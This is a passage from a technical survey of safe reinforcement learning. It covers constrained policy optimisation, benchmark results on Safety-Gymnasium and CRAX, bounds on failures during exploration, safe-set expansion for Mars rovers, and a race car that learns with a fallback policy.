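3. It raises $\lambda$ if the average cost exceeded the limit $d$ and lowers it, though never below zero, if the cost stayed under the limit. Then it starts again.

With a limit of 25, an average cost of 45 and a step size of 0.05, $\lambda$ rises by $0.05 \times (45 - 25) = 1$. Triple-Q works the same way, with $Z/\eta$ in place of $\lambda$. Because $\lambda$ rises only after the agent exceeds the limit, costs tend to swing above and below the limit. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, point out another problem when the limit is zero. Cost can't be negative, so $\lambda$ can never decrease, and the result depends heavily on its initial value.

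Some methods add a penalty to the training objective instead of adjusting a Lagrange multiplier. Most of these penalties apply only after the policy exceeds the limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) adds a small incentive for staying below the limit, which levels off so that the agent doesn't become too cautious to finish its task. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves that large enough penalties for failure can approximate a strict safety constraint as closely as desired, without a model. This result describes the optimal policy after successful learning and doesn't limit failures during training.

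Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), from 2017, tries to stay within the limit at every update. After collecting a batch with the current policy $\pi_k$, it estimates each action's advantage, which is how much more reward or cost the action brings than the policy's average choice in that state. It then looks for the new policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[A_r]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}[A_c]\le d,\qquad D(\pi_k,\pi)\le\kappa .$$

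Here $A_r$ and $A_c$ are the advantages for reward and cost, $J_c(\pi_k)$ is the current policy's cost, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The last condition defines a "trust region" by limiting how far the new action probabilities may move from the old ones. With $\gamma=0.99$, a cost limit of 25 and a current cost of 20, an average cost advantage of 0.04 gives a predicted cost of 24, which is within the limit. An advantage of 0.06 would give 26, and CPO would reject the change. If no policy in the trust region meets the limit, CPO takes a recovery step that reduces cost and ignores reward.

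CPO predicts only the total cost of a slightly different policy. The prediction uses data from states that the current policy visits, so CPO must change the policy in small steps. In practice, it relies on sampled estimates and a linear approximation of the constraint near the current policy, so actual costs can still exceed the limit.

Wagner and colleagues show how the recovery step can trap an agent when the limit is zero. In their example, the agent must enter a second state to earn its reward. One action there is safe and the other may cause harm, and the untrained agent sometimes picks the harmful one. The quickest way to reduce cost is to stop entering the second state, so CPO never increases the probability of going there, even though the agent could have learned to choose the safe action.

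The paper's own method, SB-TRPO, requires each step to achieve only a fraction of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region (75% in the experiments) and uses the remaining freedom to improve reward. It computes the best step for reward and the best step for cost, then combines them, giving the cost step just enough weight to achieve the required reduction. For an idealised version in a finite environment, the paper proves that cost converges to the lowest achievable level and reward to the highest level achievable at that cost.

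### Results on Safety-Gymnasium

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019, and Safety-Gymnasium extended it in 2023. In these simulations, a robot must reach goals, push a box or circle an area without touching hazards, or run without exceeding a speed limit. The usual cost limit is 25 per episode, and most published scores measure how well an agent stays below it. Wagner and colleagues set the limit to zero, arguing that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable.

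SB-TRPO was compared with ten other model-free methods on seven tasks. Each method was trained for 20 million steps with five random initialisations. The table gives average results at the end of training on two of the tasks. PPO and TRPO are standard ways of updating a policy, and CUP moves each update back into the region predicted to be safe.

| Method | Point Goal: reward | Cost | Episodes without violation | Car Circle: reward | Cost | Episodes without violation |
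|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% | 7.5 | 0.28 | 99% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% | 8.7 | 22 | 86% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% | 13 | 18 | 81% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 99% |
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% | 9.6 | 48 | 75% |

SB-TRPO offers the best compromise on the harder task, but it still breaks the constraint in about a third of episodes after 20 million training steps. On Point Goal, none of the eleven methods avoided violations in more than 88% of episodes, and the one that reached 88% had a reward of −2.5. On one of the speed-limit tasks, SB-TRPO and several others had no violations. Wagner and colleagues explicitly leave safety during training out of scope, assume that training takes place in simulation, and recommend extra safeguards for deployment.

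Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, built a faster benchmark modelled on Safety-Gymnasium and tested seven safe-learning methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, making 24 cases. They repeated each run of 500 million steps with ten different random seeds. They counted a trained policy as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 96% of cases but had the highest reward among safe methods in only two. P3O, a penalty method, was safe in 71% and had the highest reward in eight. PPO without any constraint was safe in 12%.

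These rankings are fragile. On CRAX, the margin of error around an average score was about 90% of the score with two seeds and 22% with five, the number Wagner and colleagues used. Changing one ordinary training parameter raised the rewards of three methods on the box-pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake the previous leader. Tomilin and colleagues didn't test model-based methods, although agents with learned world models also compete on Safety-Gymnasium. A good score also doesn't show that a policy will stay safe elsewhere, and constrained methods of this kind have failed on diabetes patients not in their training data.

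### How many failures it takes to recognise danger

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, accept that a model-free learner with no prior knowledge can't avoid unsafe events in training, and they ask how many it needs. Their simplest case is a row of machines, some of which can do damage. The learner tries them all and discards each one the first time it does damage. If a machine does damage on 1% of tries, the learner needs 100 tries on average to discard it. Discarding ten such machines takes about 1,000 tries and ten accidents.

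Their theorems give upper limits on the number of failures, so they don't establish how many are unavoidable. In this simple case, a learner that must never discard a safe machine needs at least $M$ accidents to find all $M$ unsafe ones, which is exactly the number the simple rule causes. Until an unsafe machine does damage, everything the learner has seen from it could have come from a safe one, so the learner can't discard it before its first accident. As with the $n$ unlabelled actions, building a model from scratch doesn't reduce this minimum.

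The count rises if some damage is acceptable. If a machine may do damage in up to 10% of tries, one accident isn't enough to show that it is unsafe, so the learner has to run a statistical test on each machine. If the test must tell machines above 10% from those below 5%, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly discarding a good one, the paper's bound is about 146 tries per unsafe machine. A machine just over the limit would cause about 15 accidents in that many tries.

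In a Markov decision process, harm can come several steps after the mistake. Castellano and colleagues mark an action as unsafe if it has led directly to damage or to a state in which every action is already marked. Marks thus spread backwards from the damage, and the learner comes to recognise states from which harm is unavoidable, like that of the falling tightrope walker, without learning to predict next states. The expected number of unsafe tries is at most

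$$(L+1)\,\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{p}\,\log\big(|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|+1\big),$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $L$ is the longest delay before damage can appear, and $p$ is the smallest non-zero transition probability. With 10 states, 2 actions, a delay of 3 and $p=0.1$, this comes to about 2,400. Recognising danger is much cheaper than finding the best policy, since the learner doesn't need accurate values for the safe actions. But the proof lets the learner sample any action in any state whenever it likes. A real robot can't put itself on the edge of a cliff for one step and then reappear somewhere else.

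Learning which actions are unsafe can take a lot of practice. The paper's simulated robot spent two million episodes on it in a small square room with one obstacle, and each episode ended early if the robot hit something. The robot then used what it had learned to practise reaching a goal, and it succeeded in all 100 test runs. A standard Q-learner succeeded in only 49 of 100 after 50,000 episodes, but it hadn't had the two million episodes of preparation.

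Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) needed far fewer failures in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*. They show that an agent that already has a sensible policy has to rule out only the "critical set", the dangerous actions it would otherwise prefer to its best safe option. It doesn't need to identify the other dangerous actions because it would never choose them. They tested this on a toy hovership with one state variable and one control. The learner failed four times in 20 short episodes, the last in episode 15. Its final policy was on average within 2% of the best safe one, even though it recognised only 57% of the safe actions as safe.

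This learner started with more knowledge than Castellano's. It had the sensible policy, a cautious first guess at which actions were safe, and a statistical model that assumes similar actions in similar states are about equally safe. One failure could therefore lower the estimated safety of many similar actions. The approach builds on *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019), which states that safety can be guaranteed only after the agent has learned the measure.

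Other approaches limit how fast failures accumulate. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) proves that total failures grow no faster than the square root of the number of steps if the permitted failure rate shrinks on a suitable schedule. This bound roughly doubles when training is four times as long, and it never stops growing. Without such a limit, a standard model-free agent spent about 50,000 training steps on the grass in a driving task from *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026). Agents that trained entirely inside a learned simulator spent none there, but someone must first collect driving data to build the simulator.

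### Model-free learning without unsafe exploration

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) aims to learn a near-optimal policy without visiting unsafe states. It collects data with a behaviour policy that takes only actions that keep the agent inside a safe set, and it restricts the Q-value updates to the same set. The behaviour policy doesn't have to be good at the task, but it must vary its actions enough to explore. The method doesn't predict next states.

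The prior knowledge is in the behaviour policy, which a designer writes by hand or derives from a dataset of safe behaviour. To write it by hand, the designer must already know which actions keep the agent safe, while a dataset records what someone else did without coming to harm. In practice, the method also allows a small probability of entering unsafe states. The agent can learn to choose well among actions that the behaviour policy already covers, but it won't find a better route that requires other actions.

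*SafeAdapt* (2026) certifies in advance that an agent that has learned one task safely will still be safe on that task after its policy is updated for another. It does this without full access to the first task's dynamics and without a shield that checks actions as the agent runs. It relies on labels that mark actions as safe or unsafe. An action is unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state, and a policy is safe if it picks a safe action in every state where at least one action is unsafe. The labels therefore give the agent a one-step prediction of harm, even though it can't predict which state comes next.

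## A rover that expands a known safe set

A designer can label actions as safe only where someone already knows what they lead to. On Mars, that knowledge covers little more than the ground under the rover, and the radio delay is too long for operators on Earth to approve each move. The rover can either stay where it is or use measurements of nearby ground to predict whether ground it hasn't reached is safe. Several algorithms make such predictions, and researchers have tested some of them on simulated Martian terrain.

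### Safety as being able to return

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety as being able to return. Careful skiers avoid a slope into a valley with no lift, and a novice flying a model helicopter keeps it low enough to land safely if they switch it off. In the formal definition, the agent may be recalled at a random time. An exploration policy is safe at level $p$ if some return policy then brings the agent back to its starting state with probability at least $p$. This probability accounts for the agent's uncertainty about the terrain, expressed as a belief that assigns a probability to each candidate environment.

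A single return policy has to work across the candidate models. Suppose a canyon has two exits, one leading home and the other over a cliff, and the agent can't tell which is which. A way home exists, but the agent has only a 50% chance of taking it. Averaging the candidates into one model doesn't work, because it can overstate the chance of getting home. Suppose a gate on the way home either always opens or never does, with equal probability. In the average model it opens on half of all attempts, so at least one of ten attempts succeeds with 99.9% probability. The real chance of getting through is 50%, however many times the agent tries.

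Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every problem unless P = NP. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a map. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause is satisfied if at least one of its three conditions holds. Each clause becomes a stage of the agent's journey home with three crossings, one for each condition, and a crossing is open only if its condition holds. The agent considers every choice of values equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

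The paper's practical algorithm therefore imposes a stricter condition that is easier to check. It plans with the average model but subtracts a penalty for uncertain moves. In the terrain problems, a move that succeeds with probability $q$ under the agent's belief has a penalty of $2q(1-q)$, which is zero for a certain move, 0.18 at 90% and 0.5 at 50%. The calculated return probability never exceeds the return probability under the full belief. The algorithm first finds the best way home from every state, then looks for the most informative route whose penalised return probability stays above $p$. The stricter condition rejects some routes that are safe enough, and in one small example it overestimated the chance of failure by a factor of two.

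The Mars test simulated a 2 km by 1 km area, using height data from orbit. The rover could go down slopes of 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could enter a crater it couldn't leave. It had a rough height map and measured the terrain around it more accurately as it moved. Moldovan and Abbeel scored each run of 15,000 steps by how much it reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of the height map. The score was 7,680 with a safety level of 98%, 12,660 with 90% and 35,975 with 70%. Without a safety constraint, the score was only 3,214 because the rover soon got stuck in a crater. Applying the 98% limit to the average model without the penalty did as badly.

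The 98% applies to a single plan. The algorithm makes a new plan after every step, with the current position as the new home, so small risks can add up over the mission. The rover also needs to know how terrain affects movement. Roderick and colleagues point out that Moldovan and Abbeel's agent is given a function that computes the outcome of a move from observable features of the states, in this case their heights.

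### How SafeMDP expands the safe set

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) introduced an algorithm called SafeMDP. The agent knows where every action leads, and each action from a given state always leads to the same place. It doesn't know the safety function $r(s)$, which gives each state a number that must stay at or above a threshold $h$.

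The agent estimates this function with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an estimate and an error bar at every point. The error bars are narrow near measurements and widen further away, at a rate that depends on the kernel, a formula that specifies how closely the values at two points are related.

1. The agent starts in a set of states that someone knows to be safe. It can travel between any two of them without leaving the set.
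2. The Gaussian process gives each state an interval $\mu(s)\pm\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(s)$, where $\mu$ is the estimate, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $\beta$ a caution setting. Let $l(s)$ be the highest lower end so far.
3. A new state $s$ counts as safe if some state $s'$ in the current set satisfies $l(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge h$. Here $d$ is the distance between the states and $L$, called a Lipschitz constant, limits how much the safety value can change per unit of distance.
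4. The agent excludes any state that it can't reach in one move from the current set, or from which it can't get back through states that it has judged safe.
5. Among the remaining states, the agent looks for those where a favourable measurement would certify new ground. It takes the shortest safe path to the most uncertain one, measures the safety value there and goes back to step 2.

If the assumptions hold, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the agent never enters an unsafe state during the run. It also finds everything it can safely reach, to within a chosen accuracy, after a finite number of measurements.

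The rover experiment used an area of 120 by 70 metres, divided into one-metre squares. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the researchers set the limit at 25 to leave a margin. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without attempting an unsafe move. A version without the return check soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. A version without the safety threshold crossed the crater's rim and eventually attempted an unsafe move, as did a rover that moved at random. A version that went to the most uncertain safe place, whether or not going there could show that new ground was safe, stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

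This run shows that the method can work, but it doesn't test the theorem. The theorem requires $\beta_t=2B+300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta)$, where $B$ bounds the roughness of the safety function and $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements could provide. Even with $\gamma_t=1$ and $\delta=5\%$, the interval at the first measurement would extend about 90 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. Turchetta and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 2, which gives about 1.4 standard deviations. If the statistical model is right, a move that only just passes has about an 8% chance of being below the threshold, though the five-degree margin gives some protection. They also tuned the kernel for both safety and good exploration, and decided which moves were safe from the error bars alone, without the Lipschitz rule in step 3.

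### When the assumed smoothness is wrong

Suppose the threshold is 0, the rover has established a safety value of 5 where it stands, and it assumes the value changes by at most 2 per metre. At a distance of 2.5 metres, the value should be at least $5-2\times2.5=0$, so the rule certifies everything within 2.5 metres. If the value can actually change by as much as 4 per metre, it could be $5-4\times2.5=-5$ at that distance. The rule may then certify unsafe ground, and the rover can't detect the error from its measurement. Only the ground within 1.25 metres is certain to be safe.

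If the rover assumes too high a rate, it may be unable to move at all. With an assumed rate of 10, it can certify only the ground within half a metre, so on a map of one-metre squares it cannot certify even the next square.

The roughness bound $B$ creates the same problem for the error bars. It limits the safety function's norm, a measure of how irregular the function is relative to the kernel. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports that in SafeOpt, the algorithm that SafeMDP extends to moving agents, setting the bound too low can easily lead to safety violations, while setting it too high can leave the algorithm stuck. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), no one can currently derive a valid bound from typical engineering knowledge, so no one can ensure that such algorithms are safe in practice. A physical limit on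 slope or temperature change may be easier to justify than an abstract norm, but *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) considers Lipschitz constants similarly hard to estimate. That paper's algorithm deliberately overestimates the norm from data and comes with a safety proof. Any such estimate still needs some assumption about places the agent hasn't measured, because the ground can slope gently everywhere the rover has been and end in a cliff just beyond.

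### Wheels that slip

A rover on sand may not end up where it steers, but SafeMDP requires it to move exactly as commanded. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement. Its agent knows the probability of each outcome of a move but must learn which states are safe. Before it heads for a new state, every place it might slide to on the way must be safe, and it must be able to return from each of them with probability one despite any further slips.

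The researchers ran 80 trials in eight simulated environments with hazards such as craters. The robot moved as intended only 35% of the time and otherwise slid to one of two diagonal neighbours. It reached its goal in all 80 trials without breaking the safety limit. An earlier method that doesn't account for slipping reached the goal in 35% of trials and broke the limit in 65%, even though it could check its next intended state and replan. If the trials were independent, zero violations in 80 would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate of up to 3.7%.

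The version for continuous positions doesn't guarantee that the rover can return, and its results are weaker. Over 425 runs, it reached the goal in 70% and violated the limit in 6.8%, compared with 42% and 50% for the earlier method. A variant lowers its required confidence by 1% whenever it finds nowhere new to go, down to a fixed minimum. This raised success to 88% and violations to 9.9%. Shinde and colleagues attribute the violations mainly to poorly chosen settings for the Gaussian process. In a follow-up study, they chose some of the settings by densely sampling the environment beforehand, which a real explorer can't do.

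They also applied the method to a simulated robot arm that had to push past containers of unknown weight without tipping them too far. The containers moved when the arm touched them, so the algorithm recorded the arm's position relative to each container, which kept earlier measurements useful after a container had moved. In 55 trials, one setting had an 82% success rate and a 3.6% violation rate. A setting that assumed more randomness had a 76% success rate and no violations. A real arm then got past Pringles cans in two layouts without tipping any beyond the limit.

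### Learning where actions lead

An agent that doesn't know where its actions lead needs assumptions about the dynamics to guarantee safety. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, assumes that the agent has a prior model with bounded error and that at least one policy stays within the safety limit under every model the bound allows.

*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) relies only on a known safe set and limits on how much outcomes can differ between similar states and actions. Suppose the action "forward" has taken a robot from position 0 to 1 and from position 2 to 3.2, and outcomes differ by at most 1.5 times the difference between starting positions. From position 1, "forward" must then end within 1.5 of both 1 and 3.2, so between 1.7 and 2.5. If the robot can get back to the known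 safe set from everywhere in that range, it can safely try the action. The guarantee is absolute rather than probabilistic, but it holds only if actions have fixed outcomes and the limits are correct.

Roderick and colleagues' algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration, learns dynamics that involve chance. Their example is Philippe Petit, who walked a tightrope between two skyscrapers in 1974. He could prepare on a similar rope a few feet above the ground. If a step changes his position in the same way on both ropes, practice on the low one teaches him about the high one. The agent receives a function $\alpha$ that matches outcomes in one situation with outcomes in another, and a number $\Delta$ that limits the difference between their probabilities:

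$$\sum_{s'}\big|T(s,a,s')-T(\tilde s,\tilde a,\alpha(s'))\big|\le\Delta .$$

Here $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to $s'$, and $\tilde s,\tilde a$ are the matching state and action. For two identical ropes, $\Delta$ is zero.

The agent adds an action to its safe set only once it has established a safe way back. The algorithm has a lifetime safety guarantee, and the number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than the best safe policy has a polynomial bound. Roderick and colleagues explain why they need five assumptions for this:

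- **A safe starting set.** This covers the first steps. The agent must also be able to move freely within the set so that it can experiment without getting stuck.
- **Travel throughout the larger safe region.** The agent must be able to get from any safe state to any other without danger. This excludes "safe islands", where it would be unharmed but unable to leave and might have to settle for poor rewards forever.
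- **Reasonably short journeys.** The agent learns about dangerous places by practising elsewhere, so it must be able to travel between the two in polynomial time. The paper's example of an exception is a line on which every action moves the agent left or right with equal probability. That example is too pessimistic, since the time needed grows only with the square of the distance, but it would grow exponentially if moves tended to go the wrong way.
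- **A known minimum probability $\tau$ for any possible outcome.** The agent must know everything an action could lead to before relying on it. If $\tau$ is 10%, an outcome has less than a 0.003% chance of never appearing in 100 tries. Without a minimum, a one-in-a-million fall would probably not appear at all.
- **Familiar return paths.** Every step on the way back from a new safe action must resemble something in the current safe set, with $\Delta\le\tau/4$. A difference this small can't hide an outcome whose probability is at least $\tau$. Petit must therefore be able to practise turning round and walking back as well as going forward.

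In experiments on a grid of islands and in a platform game, the safe algorithms never reached a dangerous state. Three standard exploration methods reached an average of 85, 5,016 and 915 dangerous states on the grid, and 83, 542 and 768 in the game. These methods had access to the same analogies but ignored safety when choosing actions, so the analogies alone didn't protect them.

The algorithms divide the problem differently between what the agent knows and what it learns:

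| Work | Given in advance | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel | How heights affect moves, and a rough height map | Heights, and so which moves succeed |
| Turchetta and colleagues | Where each action leads, a safe start and smoothness limits | Safety function |
| Shinde and colleagues | Probability of each outcome, a safe start and smoothness limits | Safety function |
| Bıyık and colleagues | A safe start and limits on how outcomes vary | Where each action leads |
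| Roderick and colleagues | Immediately dangerous actions, a safe start and analogies | Probability of each outcome |

All five agents predict next states at some point. SafeMDP never learns a dynamics model because it starts with a perfect one, which it needs in step 4 to find a way back.

### Where expansion stops

Yang and colleagues describe safe exploration as a search for an equilibrium. Their agent starts with an uncertain model and computes the feasible zone, the largest set of states and actions in which it can stay safe under every outcome the model allows. It explores that zone and uses the data, together with a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics, to rule out some of the outcomes the model allowed elsewhere. The more accurate model gives a larger zone, which provides more data. At the equilibrium, neither the model nor the zone can improve further.

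The final zone can depend sharply on what the agent knows at the start. One test used a simulated object whose position and speed the agent controls, with a true Lipschitz constant of 1.73. When the agent assumed 1.73 or 1.90, it explored the entire zone that would be feasible with perfect knowledge. When it assumed 2.00, an overestimate of 16%, it explored only 1.08% of that zone, and at 2.50 it explored 0.84%. The agent also started with an exact model of a small region around the object's resting state. Without that model, it explored 0.04% of the zone.

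On a simulated pendulum, the standard settings gave about 52%. Yang and colleagues can't say how much of the shortfall was unavoidable, because finding the most accurate model the data allow is also NP-hard and their algorithm only approximates it. The algorithm checks every combination of state and action, so it suits small grids better than systems like race cars, which need a learned model that can handle many continuous variables.

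When the true constant is unknown, they recommend starting with an overestimate and lowering it until the agent finds a reasonable solution, without going below the true value. It's hard to know when to stop, because if exploration stalls, nothing inside the safe set shows whether the estimate is still too high or the agent has reached the limit of what it can safely learn. Data from elsewhere can improve the estimate, but only if they cover the steepest changes the agent will meet.

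Sometimes nothing in the safe set resembles what lies beyond it. In Roderick and colleagues' platform game, two positions are analogous only if they have the same type of surface, such as concrete or ice. If the starting area were all concrete and the goal lay across ice, an agent with accurate analogies would learn nothing about ice from practicing on concrete, so it would never leave the concrete. If the designer had left surface type out of the analogies, the agent would treat ice as concrete and might slide off the edge.

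More data from the same safe set won't get the agent past this point. Someone could supply further continuity properties of the environment, as Yang and colleagues suggest, or start the agent in a separate safe region. The agent could also ask a mentor about the ice, but it would still need to know which other situations the answer applies to.

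## A race car with a learned world model and a safe fallback policy

A race car's position, speed and steering vary continuously, so its safe states don't fit on a map of one-metre squares. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) give such a car a learned world model and a cautious driving policy that it can switch to at any moment. They prove that their algorithm, SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), keeps expected cost within budget in every episode of learning. They also tested it on a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres.

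### When the car switches to its fallback policy

The fallback policy has to be safe but needn't be fast, and it may come from a simulator or recorded driving data. After each episode, the agent updates its world model, which gives a predicted next state $\mu_n(s,a)$ and an error bar $\sigma_n(s,a)$ for every state and action. Dynamics count as plausible if they stay within $\beta_n$ error bars of the prediction everywhere, where $\beta_n$ sets the level of caution. They must also have met this condition after every earlier episode, so the set of plausible dynamics never grows.

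Ideally, the agent would calculate what the fallback policy costs under the worst plausible dynamics. Searching through all of them is intractable, so SOOPER simulates only the predicted dynamics and adds a penalty for uncertainty at each step:

$$Q_n(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\big(c(s_k,a_k)+\lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\|\big)\Big].$$

The simulated run starts in state $s$ with action $a$, and the fallback policy picks every later action. The discount factor is $\gamma$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for uncertainty. If $\lambda$ is high enough, $Q_n$ is at least as high as the true cost under any plausible dynamics. Bura and colleagues' algorithm uses a similar penalty in small tables of transitions.

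At step $t$, the policy the agent is learning proposes an action $a_t$. The car carries it out only if

$$\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c_k+\gamma^t Q_n(s_t,a_t)<d,$$

where the first term is the cost so far and $d$ is the budget. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over, and in the proof it stays in control until the episode ends.

Suppose the budget is 15, the discount factor is 0.99, and the car has a cost of 6 by step 10, when later costs are weighted by $0.99^{10}\approx0.90$. The new policy proposes cutting close to a tyre. The model predicts a further cost of 5 if the car does this and then follows the fallback policy, and the uncertainty penalties add 4. The total is $6+0.90\times9\approx14.1$, so the car goes ahead. If the predicted cost were still 5 but the penalties came to 6 because the car had hardly ever driven on that part of the floor, the total would be about 15.9 and the fallback policy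 would take over.

The rule works because the agent approves an action only if it leaves enough budget for the fallback policy to finish the episode. If the next proposal fails the test, the agent can switch to the fallback, and the expected total is still below 15. The fallback policy only has to be safe from the starting state, because the test keeps the car away from places where switching would come too late.

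### Exploring inside the learned model

Between episodes, the agent trains its new policy on simulated runs in the world model, where a crash does no damage. A simulated run ends as soon as the rule would require the fallback policy. The agent then receives the reward that the fallback policy would earn from that point under the worst plausible dynamics. If the fallback policy would earn 10 from there and a careful pass on the other side of the tyre would earn 20, the new policy learns to make the pass.

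Ending simulated runs at the point where the agent would switch to the fallback policy mattered a lot. When Wendl and colleagues let the runs continue past that point, the agent still scored poorly on safety in a pole-balancing task and a simulated race, because nothing in its training discouraged it from triggering the fallback policy. When the runs ended there, it used the fallback policy less and less.

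The agent also gets a bonus for visiting states and actions with wide error bars. This makes it optimistic about unfamiliar places when it plans, although it is still pessimistic about them when it drives. It needs data from these places both to find better routes and to show that more routes are safe. Wendl and colleagues prove that total regret over $N$ episodes grows roughly as $\sqrt N$, times a factor for how hard the dynamics are to learn. For sufficiently smooth dynamics, the average regret per episode therefore goes to zero.

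### What the safety theorem assumes

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost is within budget in every episode, provided that:

- random disturbances to the motion are independent and follow a bell curve;
- the designer knows Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, reward and cost, and a bound on how rough the dynamics are relative to a chosen kernel;
- the model is well calibrated, so the true dynamics lie within its error bars everywhere, including places the car has never been;
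- the fallback policy stays within budget under all the dynamics that were plausible at the start;
- learning takes place in episodes, with someone or something returning the car to a starting position after each.

The roughness bound is the same kind of bound that engineers struggle to justify for rovers. If the bound is correct, a Gaussian process with suitable settings is well calibrated. For other kinds of model, calibration is a separate assumption.

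The theorem also requires a very large penalty $\lambda$ for uncertainty. For a system with seven state variables, such as the real car, a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the paper's formula gives $\lambda\approx361\,\beta/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the random disturbances. If $\beta$ is 2, the penalties would add up to about 72 over a run even if the model's error bars were only a thousandth of $\sigma$. The worst possible cost of a run is 100. With a cost budget much below 72, the agent would hardly ever leave its fallback policy. In practice, the researchers choose $\lambda$ themselves instead of using the formula.

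Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee limits only the average cost, which on the real car is the energy of its collisions. Discounting weakens the limit further. At 60 steps per second and a discount factor of 0.99, a collision five seconds into a run counts for only 5% of its cost. The experiments measure undiscounted cost, which is stricter. An agent that could do irreversible harm would need limits on the probability of entering particular states and a way to learn in a single run without resets, both of which Wendl and colleagues list as open problems.

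### Tests in simulation and on the real car

The main simulated test covers five tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car. In each, the fallback policy is trained in a simulator that differs from the world where the agent then learns. The race car's training simulator, unlike its test world, leaves out the interaction between tyres and ground. For the pole-balancing task, the researchers varied the length of the pole and the strength of the motor. They made each fallback policy cautious by adding a penalty during training wherever randomly altered simulators predicted different next states.

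The researchers compared SOOPER with three other methods that start from the same policy. SAILR also switches to a backup policy when an action looks too risky, while CRPO and a primal-dual (Lagrangian) method have no safety guarantee during learning. Over five random seeds, SOOPER's largest recorded cost was within the limit on every task, and its final reward was at least as high as that of any other method that also stayed within the limit. The theorem is about expected cost, and each recorded cost is likewise an average over 128 runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the limit.

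SOOPER also stayed within the limit in two harder settings. In one, the fallback policy came from a fixed set of two million recorded steps on a Safety Gym navigation task, with no simulator. In the other, the agent balanced a pole using only small greyscale images, and its model predicted how a compressed version of those images would change.

The real car runs at 60 Hz, with delays in its motors and in the cameras that track it. Its fallback policy came from a physics simulator. Over five runs on the real track, the car learned to earn roughly twice the fallback policy's reward, and its cost stayed within the limit throughout. The researchers later repeated the experiment with a fallback policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded real driving, and the cost again stayed within the limit over five seeds. The published curves show averages over the five runs, so they don't rule out single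 episodes that exceeded the limit. Still, the car learned on physical hardware, while most methods in this field have only simulated results.

### Disagreement between networks as an uncertainty estimate

Gaussian processes are too slow for this much data, so the experiments use an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same prediction task. The standard deviation of their predictions serves as the error bar. The predictions tend to differ more in places where the car has driven less often.

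The networks' predictions don't have to diverge, though. Suppose five networks have been trained only on data from a dry floor, and they predict that braking will slow the car to 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 metres per second. The standard deviation of these predictions is about 0.06. If the next stretch of floor is wet and the car is still doing 2.8, the average prediction is off by more than twelve standard deviations. The switching rule would add almost no margin for uncertainty, so it might let the car brake too late. A Gaussian process could make the same mistake, but only if one of its stated assumptions were false. For an ensemble, the theorem assumes that the error bars are right.

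Engineers can check calibration by comparing the error bars with actual errors on data the networks haven't seen, and widen the bars if necessary. This works only where they have data. Wendl and colleagues found the ensemble's estimates reliable in practice. In one supporting test, they disturbed the agent's actions by random amounts of up to 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, although the fallback policies had trained without disturbance. Costs still stayed within the limit on all the simulated tasks. They attribute this to sufficiently cautious fallback policies, so the result may reflect the policies' caution more than the accuracy of the error bars.

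### Planning safely without a switch

Before each episode, two related algorithms from the same research group choose a complete policy that should stay within budget under all plausible dynamics. They don't hand over control during the episode.

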